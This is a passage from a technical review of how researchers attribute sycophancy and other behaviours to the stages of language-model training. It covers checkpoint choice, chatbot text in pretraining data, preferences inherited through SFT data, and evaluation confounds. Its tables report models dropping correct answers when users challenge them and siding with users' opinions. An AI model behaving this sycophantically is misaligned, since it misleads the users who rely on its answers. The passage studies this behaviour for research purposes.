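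Some evidence suggests that mid-training data resembles SFT data in ways that matter for sycophancy. When Yang and colleagues scored training text along their sycophancy direction, SmolLM3's pretraining text averaged −0.069, its mid-training data +0.020 and its SFT data +0.025. For OLMo 3, the mid-training average (−0.021) fell between those for pretraining (−0.077) and SFT (+0.052). Chat-formatted text and plain text get different scores whatever their content, so the scores reflect the kind of text more than how much flattery it contains.

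Arcee AI has published a base model without these additions. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is a checkpoint of a model with 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active per token. Arcee saved it after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before lowering the learning rate or adding any instruction data. The same run produced Trinity-Large-Base, which was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens with learning-rate annealing, and Trinity-Large-Preview, a lightly post-trained chat model.

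Arcee AI says in its *Trinity Large* announcement that most base releases contain some instruction data, and that researchers need a real baseline to see what a model learned from pretraining data alone. Such a checkpoint can still be tested, and with eight worked examples in the prompt it solves about 80% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

TrueBase is less useful for isolating the effect of the instruction data. Trinity-Large-Base was trained on 7 trillion more tokens, with a different data mix and a lower final learning rate, any of which could explain a difference between the two. Researchers also can't use the family to study preference tuning directly, because it has no separate SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints.

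### How the choice of starting point reverses a result

Developers use "base model" for checkpoints from different points in training. The released OLMo base models come from after mid-training, while SmolLM3's comes from before it, with the mid-trained model published as a separate checkpoint. SmolLM3's mid-training also differed from OLMo's because it used worked reasoning in chat format, which other developers might have counted as SFT.

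SmolLM3 therefore has two plausible "before" checkpoints for SFT. The first three rows below come from SycEval and the last from the opinion test. All figures are percentages from Yang and colleagues, and differences are in percentage points.

| Measure | Base | After mid-training | After SFT | Change from base to SFT | Change from mid-training to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer, all questions | 65.9 | 24.5 | 53.4 | −12.5 | +28.9 |
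| Mathematics only | 65.6 | 8.2 | 37.0 | −28.6 | +28.8 |
| Medical only | 66.1 | 69.6 | 86.0 | +19.9 | +16.4 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.4 | 96.1 | 91.8 | +20.4 | −4.3 |

On SycEval as a whole, SFT made SmolLM3 less sycophantic if "before" means the base model, and much more sycophantic if it means the mid-trained checkpoint. The 95% margins on the three scores are about 2 points each, so chance can't explain the reversal. On the opinion test, SFT increased sycophancy relative to the base model and reduced it relative to the mid-trained checkpoint. Another checkpoint, trained for long documents, scored 50.6% on SycEval, and using it as "before" would make the effect of SFT close to zero.

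The SycEval reversal comes only from the mathematics questions. Mid-training on worked reasoning cut the rate on these from 65.6% to 8.2%, and SFT then undid about half of the improvement. SFT therefore appears to lower the rate if the comparison starts before mid-training and to raise it if the comparison starts after. On medical questions, SFT raised the rate from either starting point.

The overall score also exaggerates the swing. It counts only challenges that followed a correct first answer, and the mid-trained model got more mathematics questions right than the base model. Judging by the scores and their margins, mathematics made up about three-quarters of the mid-trained model's challenges, compared with roughly half of the base model's. If the two subjects counted equally, the base, mid-trained and SFT models would score about 66%, 39% and 62%. SFT's improvement on the base model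 would shrink to about 4 points, while the rise from the mid-trained checkpoint would still be about 23.

The 8.2% may be partly an artefact of how the model writes. The mid-trained checkpoint puts its reasoning into its answer without marking where the reasoning ends, and when Yang and colleagues asked it for one-word verdicts on Reddit posts, it never gave a usable one. SycEval limits replies to 756 tokens, so some replies to challenges may have run out of space before they reached an answer. A reply that the judge marks as off-topic never counts as giving way.

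Researchers measuring the effect of SFT should start from the mid-trained checkpoint, because SFT came after it. The base model is the right starting point for measuring the effect of everything after ordinary pretraining. This choice doesn't affect the result for the preference stage, where the starting checkpoint is not in doubt.

### Chatbot text from the web

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many chatbot transcripts, articles quoting chatbots and pages written by chatbots have appeared on the web. A base model trained on this text might already behave like an assistant. If so, it would also have picked up some effects of other companies' preference tuning.

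Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested this by comparing Pythia, whose pretraining data (the Pile) dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, with OLMo 2, whose pretraining data includes them. Šekrst asked dozens of pretraining checkpoints of each model whether the model was conscious or had feelings. The question was framed in five ways, which included asking it directly and having the model continue a story in which someone questions a chatbot. Šekrst then counted the continuations in which the model spoke as an AI in the first person.

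Šekrst predicted that pretraining on more recent web text would teach a model to talk like a chatbot, but the prediction failed. Pythia-410M talked like a chatbot in 62 of 42,500 continuations (0.15%), and on inspection all 62 were accidental. OLMo 2 1B's rate was 1.8% at the final base checkpoint and 31.1% after SFT.

The wording of the training data helps explain why. Šekrst counted stock phrases in the post-training data and in both pretraining collections, using an earlier version of OLMo 2's pretraining data as a stand-in.

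| Occurrences per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma (stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data) | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |

Multiplying the rates by the size of each collection gives about 730 uses of the first phrase in 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma and about 1,700 in the 0.65 billion tokens of SFT data. Šekrst measured how likely the model was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The probability stayed near zero throughout pretraining, including at eight checkpoints from mid-training, then rose from 0.0013 to 0.246 during SFT. Mid-training quadrupled the same model's how-to score, so mid-training can improve a skill associated with assistants without making the model describe itself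 as one.

Part of the jump from 1.8% to 31.1% comes from the prompt format, though. Šekrst gave the base model plain text and the SFT checkpoint its chat template. When the SFT checkpoint also got plain text, it spoke as an AI in only 7.1% of continuations, which is still about four times the base model's rate.

The base model had learned how chatbots talk. Across its pretraining checkpoints, 74% of its first-person AI statements came in response to the story framing. They appeared in about 7% of the story continuations, compared with 0.8% of responses when Šekrst asked the question directly. Studies that prompt a base model with "User" and "Assistant" labels, as Huang and Cai did, set it up to play an assistant, so its answers are more likely to draw on any chatbot text it was trained on.

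Šekrst's evidence covers only statements about being an AI, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. A base model could learn an assistant's manner, such as agreeing warmly with whatever the user says, without ever calling itself an AI. Larger base models trained on more recent web pages may also have learned more assistant behavior.

Developers also add model-written text to pretraining on purpose, and phrase counts would largely miss it. Gupta and colleagues suspected that such text caused the unusual results for Qwen 2.5's base model. It also affects TrueBase, Arcee's clean baseline. The 17 trillion pretraining tokens for Trinity Large include over 8 trillion synthetic ones, which the company says came from methods of rephrasing existing text. TrueBase learned from the first 10 trillion tokens, and the last two phases of pretraining used the other 7 trillion. Unless some of the synthetic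 text went unused, more than a trillion tokens of it must have been in TrueBase's training data. "No instruction data" therefore doesn't mean that people wrote all the text, and TrueBase could have picked up habits of the rephrasing models.

### Preferences inherited through SFT answers

Zephyr's SFT data came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Tülu 3's came partly from GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained both GPT models on human preferences before they generated this data.

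With enough SFT examples, a model comes to write like the author of the answers. Call the model that wrote the answers the teacher, $\pi_T$. If the teacher's own preference tuning reached the ideal RLHF solution, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x) \approx \pi_T(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r_T(x,y)/\beta_T\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the teacher before preference tuning and $r_T$ is the reward its developer used. The term for the raters' taste, $\exp(r_T/\beta_T)$, is now part of the SFT checkpoint, although the student's developer has not yet used a single preference pair.

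Suppose a teacher and a student both agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time as base models. The teacher's preference tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 9, raising its rate to 69%. The student is trained to imitate the teacher's answers and also reaches 69%. The student's own DPO stage then multiplies the odds by 1.2, raising its rate to 73%. A researcher with all the student's checkpoints would attribute 49 points to SFT and 4 to preference tuning. Both figures correctly describe the student's stages, but most of the 49 points exist because the teacher's raters liked agreement.

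A student that inherits sycophancy from its teacher can still show a large difference at the DPO stage. If the student's preference pairs had had as strong an effect as the teacher's, its rate would have risen from 69% to 95%. A small difference shows that one set of pairs added little to one SFT checkpoint, but preference tuning in general may still play a large part in sycophancy, because the SFT score may itself be a product of it.

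Yang and colleagues argue that preference tuning is not the primary cause of sycophancy. The main gap in their argument, which they acknowledge, is that frontier models wrote a sizeable portion of the SFT data for all three of their series, and they could not trace the influence of those models' preference training. They also suggest that developers' choices of data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences. But when a developer trains a model on a chatbot's answers, the model can learn human preferences from them.

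Yang and colleagues' results contain some signs of inheritance. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes replies from ordinary people, which the same judge scored. On open-ended requests for advice, people reassured the asker in 19% of replies and avoided direct guidance in 19%. The three base models reassured the asker in 37% to 47% of their coherent replies and avoided direct guidance in 37% to 59%. After SFT, these ranges rose to 65% to 84% and 87% to 90%. SFT moved the models much further from the way these people gave advice, as one would expect if the training examples came from chatbots. But people hired to write an assistant's answers might also be more reassuring than the people in this sample, so the gap alone doesn't identify the teacher models as the cause.

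The scores for individual datasets are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The lowest-scoring SFT dataset in Tülu 3 was OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. Yang and colleagues also scored the Stanford Human Preferences data, which consists of Reddit replies and readers' votes on them, and it scored below both the SFT and preference data for every model. But in SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, the lowest scores went to data on using software tools, so a low score may just reflect a dry tone. An average over Reddit replies also gives little information about which replies the voters preferred.

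The phrase counts are more direct evidence that chatbots' habits reach models through SFT. A person writing an example answer has little reason to begin with "as an AI language model", yet the phrase is nearly 10,000 times as frequent in OLMo 2's SFT data as in Dolma. Tunstall and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and filtered out the disclaimers before training Zephyr. Stock phrases like these are easy to filter, but agreement with the user is much harder to remove because it has no fixed wording.

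### Which series are affected, and what would help

No published series with a separate SFT checkpoint is free of all these problems.

| Series | Is mid-training inside the released base model? | Chatbot text in the pretraining data | Who wrote the SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Not disclosed | Probably little, since the data ends in September 2022 | Largely people, but Meta never released the SFT checkpoint |
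| Zephyr | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Tülu 2 | Not disclosed | Probably little (Llama 2 base) | People and models, including ChatGPT |
| Tülu 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | People and models, including GPT-4o |
| OLMo 2 | Yes, but earlier checkpoints are public | Present but rare, judging by stock phrases | A variant of Tülu 3's data |
| OLMo 3 | Yes, but earlier checkpoints are public | Not measured, though the data is public | Partly frontier models |
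| SmolLM3 | No, it has its own checkpoint | Not measured, though much of the data is public | Partly frontier models |

Llama 2 probably has the least inherited preference in its SFT data, but nobody outside Meta can check.

Mid-training is the easiest of these problems to deal with. For OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, researchers can run the same test on the last checkpoint from main pretraining, the released base model and the SFT checkpoint, and report all three results. Starting a new training run from the earlier checkpoint is a less reliable control, because a stage can have a much smaller effect on an immature model, whether or not mid-training had already taught it the skill. Chang and colleagues applied one recipe of SFT and reinforcement learning to OLMo 3 7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The reinforcement-learning stage added 3.6 points to the how-to score when they started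 from a checkpoint a tenth of the way through pretraining, and 20.3 when they started from one at the end.

For web text, researchers can search the published pretraining data for chatbot transcripts, as Šekrst did for stock phrases. They can also test the base model with and without a prompt that casts it as an assistant. A large gap would suggest that the model is imitating chatbots that appear in its pretraining data. Only a developer, or someone else able to pay for pretraining, can retrain the model without the transcripts and see what changes.

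Measuring inherited preferences would take a new SFT run. A researcher could train two SFT checkpoints from the same base model, one on answers that people wrote and one on a chatbot's answers to the same prompts, and then run the same DPO stage on both. The difference between the two SFT checkpoints would show how much sycophancy came from the chatbot's answers. An SFT run the size of Tülu 3 8B's costs only about $400, but human answers are harder to get. Meta has not published the answers its annotators wrote for Llama 2, and they cover only about 3% as many prompts as Tülu 3's SFT data.

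## What else differs between two checkpoints in a series?

Even when the "before" checkpoint has had none of the later training, two checkpoints can score differently for reasons unrelated to the stage between them. They may need different prompts, quality checks may remove different answers from each, or their answers may differ in length. The developer may also have changed several things in one step, or started that step from a different model than a researcher assumes.

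### Prompt format

A base model that was not trained with a chat template may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Researchers can use the template anyway, replace it with plain labels, or put a few worked examples before each question. This choice can greatly change the base model's score.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured how similar language models' answers are in meaning, wording and layout. They compared the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on 300 open-ended requests, such as asking for gift ideas or a joke. Because base models tend to be unstable when asked directly, the researchers put three worked examples before each request to a base model. They wrote two versions of the examples with the same content, one with formatting marks such as bullet points and bold text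 and one without.

They then had another model discard answers that were off-topic, unfinished or cluttered with text not meant for the user.

| Base model | Discarded, examples with formatting marks | Discarded, examples without |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the base of Tülu 3) | 9.0% | 17.7% |

Removing the marks doubled the share of unusable answers from the Llama model and multiplied OLMo's by 2.7. The finished OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models lost less than 2% of their answers. Examples with bullet points also show a base model how to lay out a reply, so they may be why a base model uses more lists than the SFT checkpoint, if it does.

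Qiu and colleagues use the base models only as a reference and draw their conclusions from the three later checkpoints, because those all received the same kind of prompt. The average distance in meaning between OLMo 3's answers and Tülu 3's fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 at the final checkpoint.

The size of an effect can depend almost entirely on the prompt format. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model adopts its user's way of writing. The score is 1 if the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies don't differ at all. The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.413 on informal English with the chat template. The main results table gives 0.023 for the same checkpoint and cue, apparently with a different prompt format. After DPO the score was 0.009, so the drop from base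 to DPO is either 0.404 or 0.014, depending on which base score is used.

Confounds from prompt format are easy to avoid when studying the preference stage, because the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints have both been trained with the chat template. For a comparison that starts from the base model, researchers should try at least two formats and report the results for each, since an effect that appears in only one may come from the prompt.

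### Answers that a filter removes

Researchers have good reason to discard incoherent answers. For example, garbled text looks varied, so keeping it would make a base model seem more creative than it is. But discarding answers changes which questions the comparison covers, and a base model probably fails more often on harder questions.

Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and two checkpoints are equally reliable, making mistakes on 10% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. The base model gives coherent answers to only some of the questions.

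| | Easy answers kept | Hard answers kept | Expected mistakes | Mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55 | 15 | 11.5 | 16% |
| Tuned model | 60 | 40 | 22 | 22% |

The tuned model appears to be 6 points worse because the filter removed most of the base model's hard questions.

The remedy is to compare the checkpoints only on requests that all of them answered coherently. Qiu and colleagues kept a request only if every checkpoint had at least 30 usable answers to it, which left 263 of the 300. In a parallel comparison of 18 finished models, 279 remained. Filtering this way makes the comparison fair but limits it to requests that base models can handle, so a study should report how many requests it dropped and what they were like.

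A filter can also remove the behaviour under study. Qiu and colleagues count a refusal as an irrelevant answer, which is reasonable for harmless requests. The same rule would have deleted nearly all of the SFT checkpoint's answers to the harmful requests that Xiao and Aranguri studied, and so hidden the change at the DPO stage.

### Sampling settings

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. The main setting is temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples according to the model's probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

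Yao and colleagues found that post-training tends to concentrate probability on a model's first choice. The same temperature therefore affects two checkpoints differently. In a made-up multiple-choice question with four options, a model gives the correct option a probability of 60% before post-training and the others 20%, 10% and 10%. Afterwards it gives the correct option 96%.

| Temperature | Correct before | Correct after | Apparent gain |
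|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 86% | 99.9% | 14 points |
| 1 | 60% | 96% | 36 points |

Both checkpoints rank the correct answer first, so post-training did not teach the model which option is right. The 36-point gain still benefits anyone who uses the model at temperature 1, but calling it a gain in knowledge would be misleading.

Qiu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, cutting off the least likely tokens, and they warn that their distances may change under other settings. At temperature 0, base models often get stuck repeating themselves. Repeated runs can also differ, and Ettinger and colleagues ran their tool-use tests three times at temperature 0 and averaged the results. Researchers can guard against these problems by reporting results at temperatures 0 and 1. When the answer is a single letter, they can read its probability directly instead of sampling.

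### Answer length

The bias towards longer answers affects even preference pairs made without a judge, because larger models write longer answers than smaller ones. Ettinger and colleagues limited this bias for OLMo 3 Instruct by removing chat and multi-turn pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

Response length can change a score even when quality stays the same. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing a false claim, a 5-sentence answer has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 15-sentence answer has a 26% chance. Counting answers with a false claim would therefore make the wordier checkpoint look much less truthful. On the other hand, Ettinger and colleagues say that scores on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and AIME rise with response length. A token limit lowers the wordier checkpoint's score if it cuts off the response before the answer.

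Some automated similarity measures are barely affected by length. Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in form. The ratings correlated fairly well with similarity in length (0.41), but a standard similarity score, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts, barely did (0.08). If preference tuning doubled the length of a model's answers, readers would notice, but a study that relied on such a score might report little change.

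Researchers should report the average length beside every score and, where they can, count faults per sentence or per hundred words.

Length also matters in measurements made from the weights. Kou and colleagues tested whether DPO favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. They calculated how much DPO changed the per-token probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in Standard English. DPO favoured matching British or Australian spelling in nine of ten lineages. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, where the difference was −0.031 in log-probability per token. After they adjusted for each reply's length and its probability under the SFT checkpoint, the difference became +0.012, in line with the other lineages.

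Kou and colleagues link the reversal to the 32B model's DPO stage. That stage raised the probability of replies that were unlikely under the SFT checkpoint, and it did so far more than in any other lineage. Replies in dialect are presumably among these. The adjustment is sensible, but they fitted it to each lineage after seeing the 32B result. The analysis they had planned in advance showed a clear effect in only two of the ten lineages. The paper rightly reports both versions, since the adjustment changes the sign of the result.

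### One step, several changes

Moving from SFT to DPO changes the training objective, but developers usually change the data too. Ettinger and colleagues list the prompt sources for OLMo 3 Instruct, from which each source's share can be calculated.

| Type of prompt | Share of SFT prompts | Share of DPO prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Following precise instructions | 6.4% | 16.1% |
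| Science | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 21.9% | 0% |
| Tool use | 10.6% | 0% |
| Multi-turn conversations written for the DPO stage | 0% | 3.8% |

If OLMo 3 Instruct became more cautious at the DPO stage, the cause might be the contrast between chosen and rejected answers or the larger share of safety prompts. If it got worse at using tools, the cause might be the preference pairs or a whole training stage without tool use.

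The step from the base model to SFT bundles even more, and its effects are often larger. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether models can look something up in their own prompt. Each prompt lists several names with a one-word task for each, adds some distracting text, and then asks for the task that belongs to one of the names. On 400 prompts, the checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B failed this many times:

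| Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |

Ravulapalli and Chadha call the comparisons observational and say that these do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. They do not claim that imitating example answers taught the model to look things up. The improvement could come from the content of the SFT examples, from extra training on carefully selected text, or from practice at answering questions in any form. The fall from 58 to 49 is about one standard error, so the results provide almost no information about DPO. Other researchers can't yet check the counts, because the raw trials and the script that summarises them are not in the public release.

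The chat template can add another difference. The template for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chat models inserts a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) whenever the user doesn't supply one, telling the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. A comparison between a base model given plain text and a chat model given the default template then includes the effect of that instruction. Researchers can avoid this by printing the exact text each checkpoint receives and setting the system prompt themselves.

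The effects of bundled training data are harder to separate, because someone has to repeat the stage with only one thing changed, as Blank and colleagues did for Tülu 3.

### Finding the real parent

Model names don't reliably show which checkpoint a training stage started from. In their study of weight changes, Ruscio and Thompson listed public models in a table with columns for base, SFT, DPO and ORPO (another preference method). The SFT column includes Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, although Meta also trained both on preferences. For Mistral 7B, the table puts Mistral AI's Instruct model in the SFT column and Zephyr in the DPO column, but Hugging Face trained Zephyr from its own SFT checkpoint, mistral-7b-sft-beta.

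Mistral 7B Instruct and Zephyr therefore share only a base model, whose weights can be written $W_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$W_{\text{Zephyr}} - W_{\text{Instruct}} = (W_{\text{Zephyr}} - W_0) - (W_{\text{Instruct}} - W_0).$$

Subtracting Mistral AI's post-trained model from Zephyr gives a difference that reflects everything Hugging Face and Mistral AI each did after pretraining, and Zephyr's DPO stage is only one part of that. Comparing the two models' behaviour would have the same problem.

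The mislabelling does little harm to Ruscio and Thompson's main result, because they subtract the base model in each case, and it is a true ancestor of both. They isolate the DPO stage only in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, where the labelled parent is correct. But the labels would mislead anyone using the table to find SFT and DPO pairs for another study.

Their measurements also suggest a way to detect a wrongly identified parent checkpoint. For each model, they calculated the stable rank of the change in its final output matrix since the base model. Stable rank is a rough count of the independent directions over which the change is spread.

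| Base model | Model listed as SFT | Model listed as DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 | 1.4 |

In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 the two values match, as they should when DPO changes the SFT checkpoint only slightly. The values are far apart for Mistral, as expected of two models trained separately, and also for Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama DPO model comes from an individual's account, and either it did not start from Meta's Instruct model or its DPO run changed the output matrix a great deal. Measuring the distance between the weights is a more direct check. After a light DPO stage, a model should be much closer to the checkpoint it started from than to the base model.

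Some community models, by contrast, barely differ from the checkpoint before them. Ruscio and Thompson left out a DPO version of Llama 3 8B because the matrices they measured had hardly changed, and a DPO version of Qwen 2.5 7B because it matched the SFT model to four decimal places. Perhaps the training was too weak, or someone uploaded the wrong file. A researcher who compared only the Qwen models' answers would conclude that DPO has no effect on behaviour. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's first takes minutes and would prevent this mistake. Successful training can also produce a small change, as in the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 70B, but two nearly identical files cannot show what DPO does.

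Ettinger and colleagues report that they started the SFT stage of OLMo 3 Instruct from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think, the line trained to write out long reasoning, rather than from the base model. They did this because it gave better results. In a test at 7B, adding the Think stage raised the average over a set of benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8 and the MATH score from 60.3 to 65.9. The answers stayed short and had no leftover reasoning in them, so a researcher would not notice the extra stage from the model's output.

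OLMo 3's Instruct SFT checkpoint was trained from its Think SFT checkpoint, so comparing it with the base model measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT on different data. To measure the effect of the Instruct data alone, a researcher should compare the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the Think SFT checkpoint, which Ai2 has published. This does not affect the comparison between the Instruct SFT and DPO checkpoints.

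Averages over several lineages can hide a similar mismatch. In Kou and colleagues' main table, the first-checkpoint column reports the base model for most lineages but the SFT checkpoint for the Tülu models, because Meta requires people to request access to the Llama base models. The fall in OLMo 2 7B's use of British spelling, from 0.171 to 0.058, therefore covers both SFT and DPO, while the fall in Tülu 3 8B's, from 0.130 to 0.085, covers only DPO. Kou and colleagues mark the affected rows, and anyone who averages the column needs to treat them separately.

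### Which checkpoint the developer chose to publish

Developers train many versions of a model at each stage and publish the one they like best. For the DPO stage of OLMo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the limit on length differences. They picked the highest-scoring checkpoint for each length limit, then chose among these by weighing scores against length and by a "vibe test", in which people try the model and judge how it feels to use. They ran the reinforcement-learning stage on two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better on the vibe test. They chose the final checkpoint to release based on scores, length and another vibe test.

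Choosing the run with the best score introduces a bias that grows with the number of runs. Suppose all the runs at a stage are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 3 runs will score about 0.8 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above it. If a developer picked the SFT checkpoint from 3 runs and the DPO checkpoint from 20, DPO would appear to add about a point even if it did nothing. If the variation comes from the test, this apparent gain disappears when researchers use a different test. If it comes from training, they are studying an unusually good run, and they would have to repeat the stage to find out how much better it is than a typical one.

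The vibe test matters more for questions about pleasing people, because it lets human preferences affect the model without passing through any preference data. If staff chose a candidate because they enjoyed its warmer or more agreeable manner, the published DPO checkpoint would be more agreeable than a typical product of the same training, and searching the preference pairs would not reveal the cause.

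Researchers can reduce the selection bias by testing behaviours the developer didn't use to choose the checkpoint, though these are hard to identify when the developer relied on vibe tests. When they compare a DPO checkpoint with the final model, they should also check that the final model was trained from that checkpoint and not another candidate. Developers could help by publishing a few of the runs they rejected.

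### Measuring tools and file versions

Some measurements use a tool that researchers fit to one checkpoint, and it can become less accurate on later ones. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the right answer to a question, from a model's activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe on OLMo 3 7B's base model and applied it to checkpoints from the run that trained RL-Zero on code. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they trained a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. Using only the original probe would make the loss of information look about twice as large. Researchers should refit a probe at every checkpoint and report both results.

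The same measure can give different values in separate runs. Ruscio and Thompson measured how concentrated the weight change in Mistral 7B Instruct is relative to a random change, and got 2.59 in their main run, 2.22 in a test of different reference texts and 1.77 in a third calculation. They advise readers to compare values only within one table. Comparing two checkpoints requires using the same code and reference text in the same run.

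Checkpoint files also need checking for duplicates. Ravulapalli and Chadha left Pythia-2.8B out of their study of pretraining because some of its published checkpoints had duplicate weights. A plot of that model's behaviour over pretraining would have been flat where two points were the same model. Comparing the files' checksums, short codes calculated from their contents, reveals such duplicates before any experiment.

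Developers can also replace files after release, for example to correct a chat template or setting, or to upload better weights. Hugging Face stores each model as a repository with a version history, and its software downloads the latest version unless the user asks for another. Developers often store intermediate checkpoints as named branches, whose contents can also change. Every version has a commit hash, a code that always refers to the same files. Researchers should record the hash of both checkpoints, because someone who later downloads them by name alone may get different models.

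## Which sets of checkpoints change only the preference step?

In a product series, the step from one checkpoint to the next usually changes the data, the training objective and the choice of run at once. Some researchers have instead trained sets of models for comparison, starting every model from the same checkpoint and changing one thing about the preference step at a time. A set that covers every combination of two factors, such as five datasets and two algorithms, is called a grid. The best-known sets date from 2023 and 2024, so their models are old by current standards.

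### Changing the raters

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can stand in for human raters. The team applied SFT on 10,000 examples to a 7B model from Meta's original LLaMA family, then collected two sets of judgements on the resulting model's answers to another 10,000 instructions. One set came from crowdworkers and cost $3,000. The other came from OpenAI's models, which the team prompted in 13 different ways to act as a pool of raters. The simulated pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

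People are inconsistent, so the team also flipped a quarter of the pool's judgements at random before training on them. For comparison, they also trained a model on judgements from a single GPT-4 prompt with no flips. Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training after SFT | How often people preferred the model to Davinci003 |
|---|---|
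| None | 44% |
| PPO on human judgements | 55% |
| PPO on judgements from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO on judgements from the simulated pool, with flips | 43% |

The last three models share a starting checkpoint and an algorithm, though the team chose the number of training steps separately for each. Each percentage has a standard error of just under 2 points, so the gap between human and GPT-4 judgements is about two standard errors. Training on the noisy pool didn't improve the model.

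Dubois and colleagues still recommend the noisy pool for research because it reproduces a problem that human judgements cause. With either, further training against the reward model first raised the win rate and then lowered it. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall. GPT-4 judged much of the preference data for Zephyr and Tülu 2, so these series may understate how quickly training on human judgements starts to lower the win rate.

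The paper's main result is a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human pipelines, meaning they rank the methods in nearly the same order. The correlation includes several models that the team did not train, such as ChatGPT, and drops to 0.94 without them. It also reflects two changes at once, because the simulated pipeline uses simulated raters for both training and the final comparison.

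Even with everything else fixed, the comparison doesn't show what the raters rewarded. The average answer grew from 278 characters after SFT to 637 after PPO (the paper gives the second figure in tokens, apparently by mistake). Both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters preferred longer answers, so some of the 11-point gain from human judgements may be due to length.

### Changing the data or the algorithm

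The Tülu 2 developers used their own 13B SFT checkpoint for a larger experiment. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from this checkpoint and used DPO to train a separate model on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks, grouped into categories such as safety and coding. The SFT checkpoint averaged 56.8, and the DPO models' averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

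The choice of data hardly affected factual knowledge, on which the 14 models scored within a point of each other. Safety scores ranged from 58.1 to 93.1, compared with 91.8 for the SFT checkpoint. The two models with the lowest safety scores were trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Most of the other datasets barely changed the safety score, so someone who had only a model trained on those votes could easily conclude, wrongly, that DPO makes models unsafe.

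The amount of data also mattered. With 500,000 pairs based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, DPO raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 67.4. With 60,908 pairs from the same source, the score was 56.2.

For five datasets, the team trained a second model with PPO, using the same starting checkpoint and labelled pairs. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all categories |
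|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar (ranked by a model) | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Mean | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues list safety among the areas where PPO improves most on DPO, but the whole gain comes from Chatbot Arena. Without that dataset, the mean difference is −0.2. The coding result is more reliable because PPO led on all five datasets. For truthfulness, DPO led on four datasets and PPO led on UltraFeedback, which was used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2, so a comparison on that dataset alone would have given the opposite result from the other four.

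Even in this comparison, the methods differ in more than their formula, because only PPO trains on answers that the model writes. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems without being asked, which may explain their better reasoning scores.

### Changing the base model

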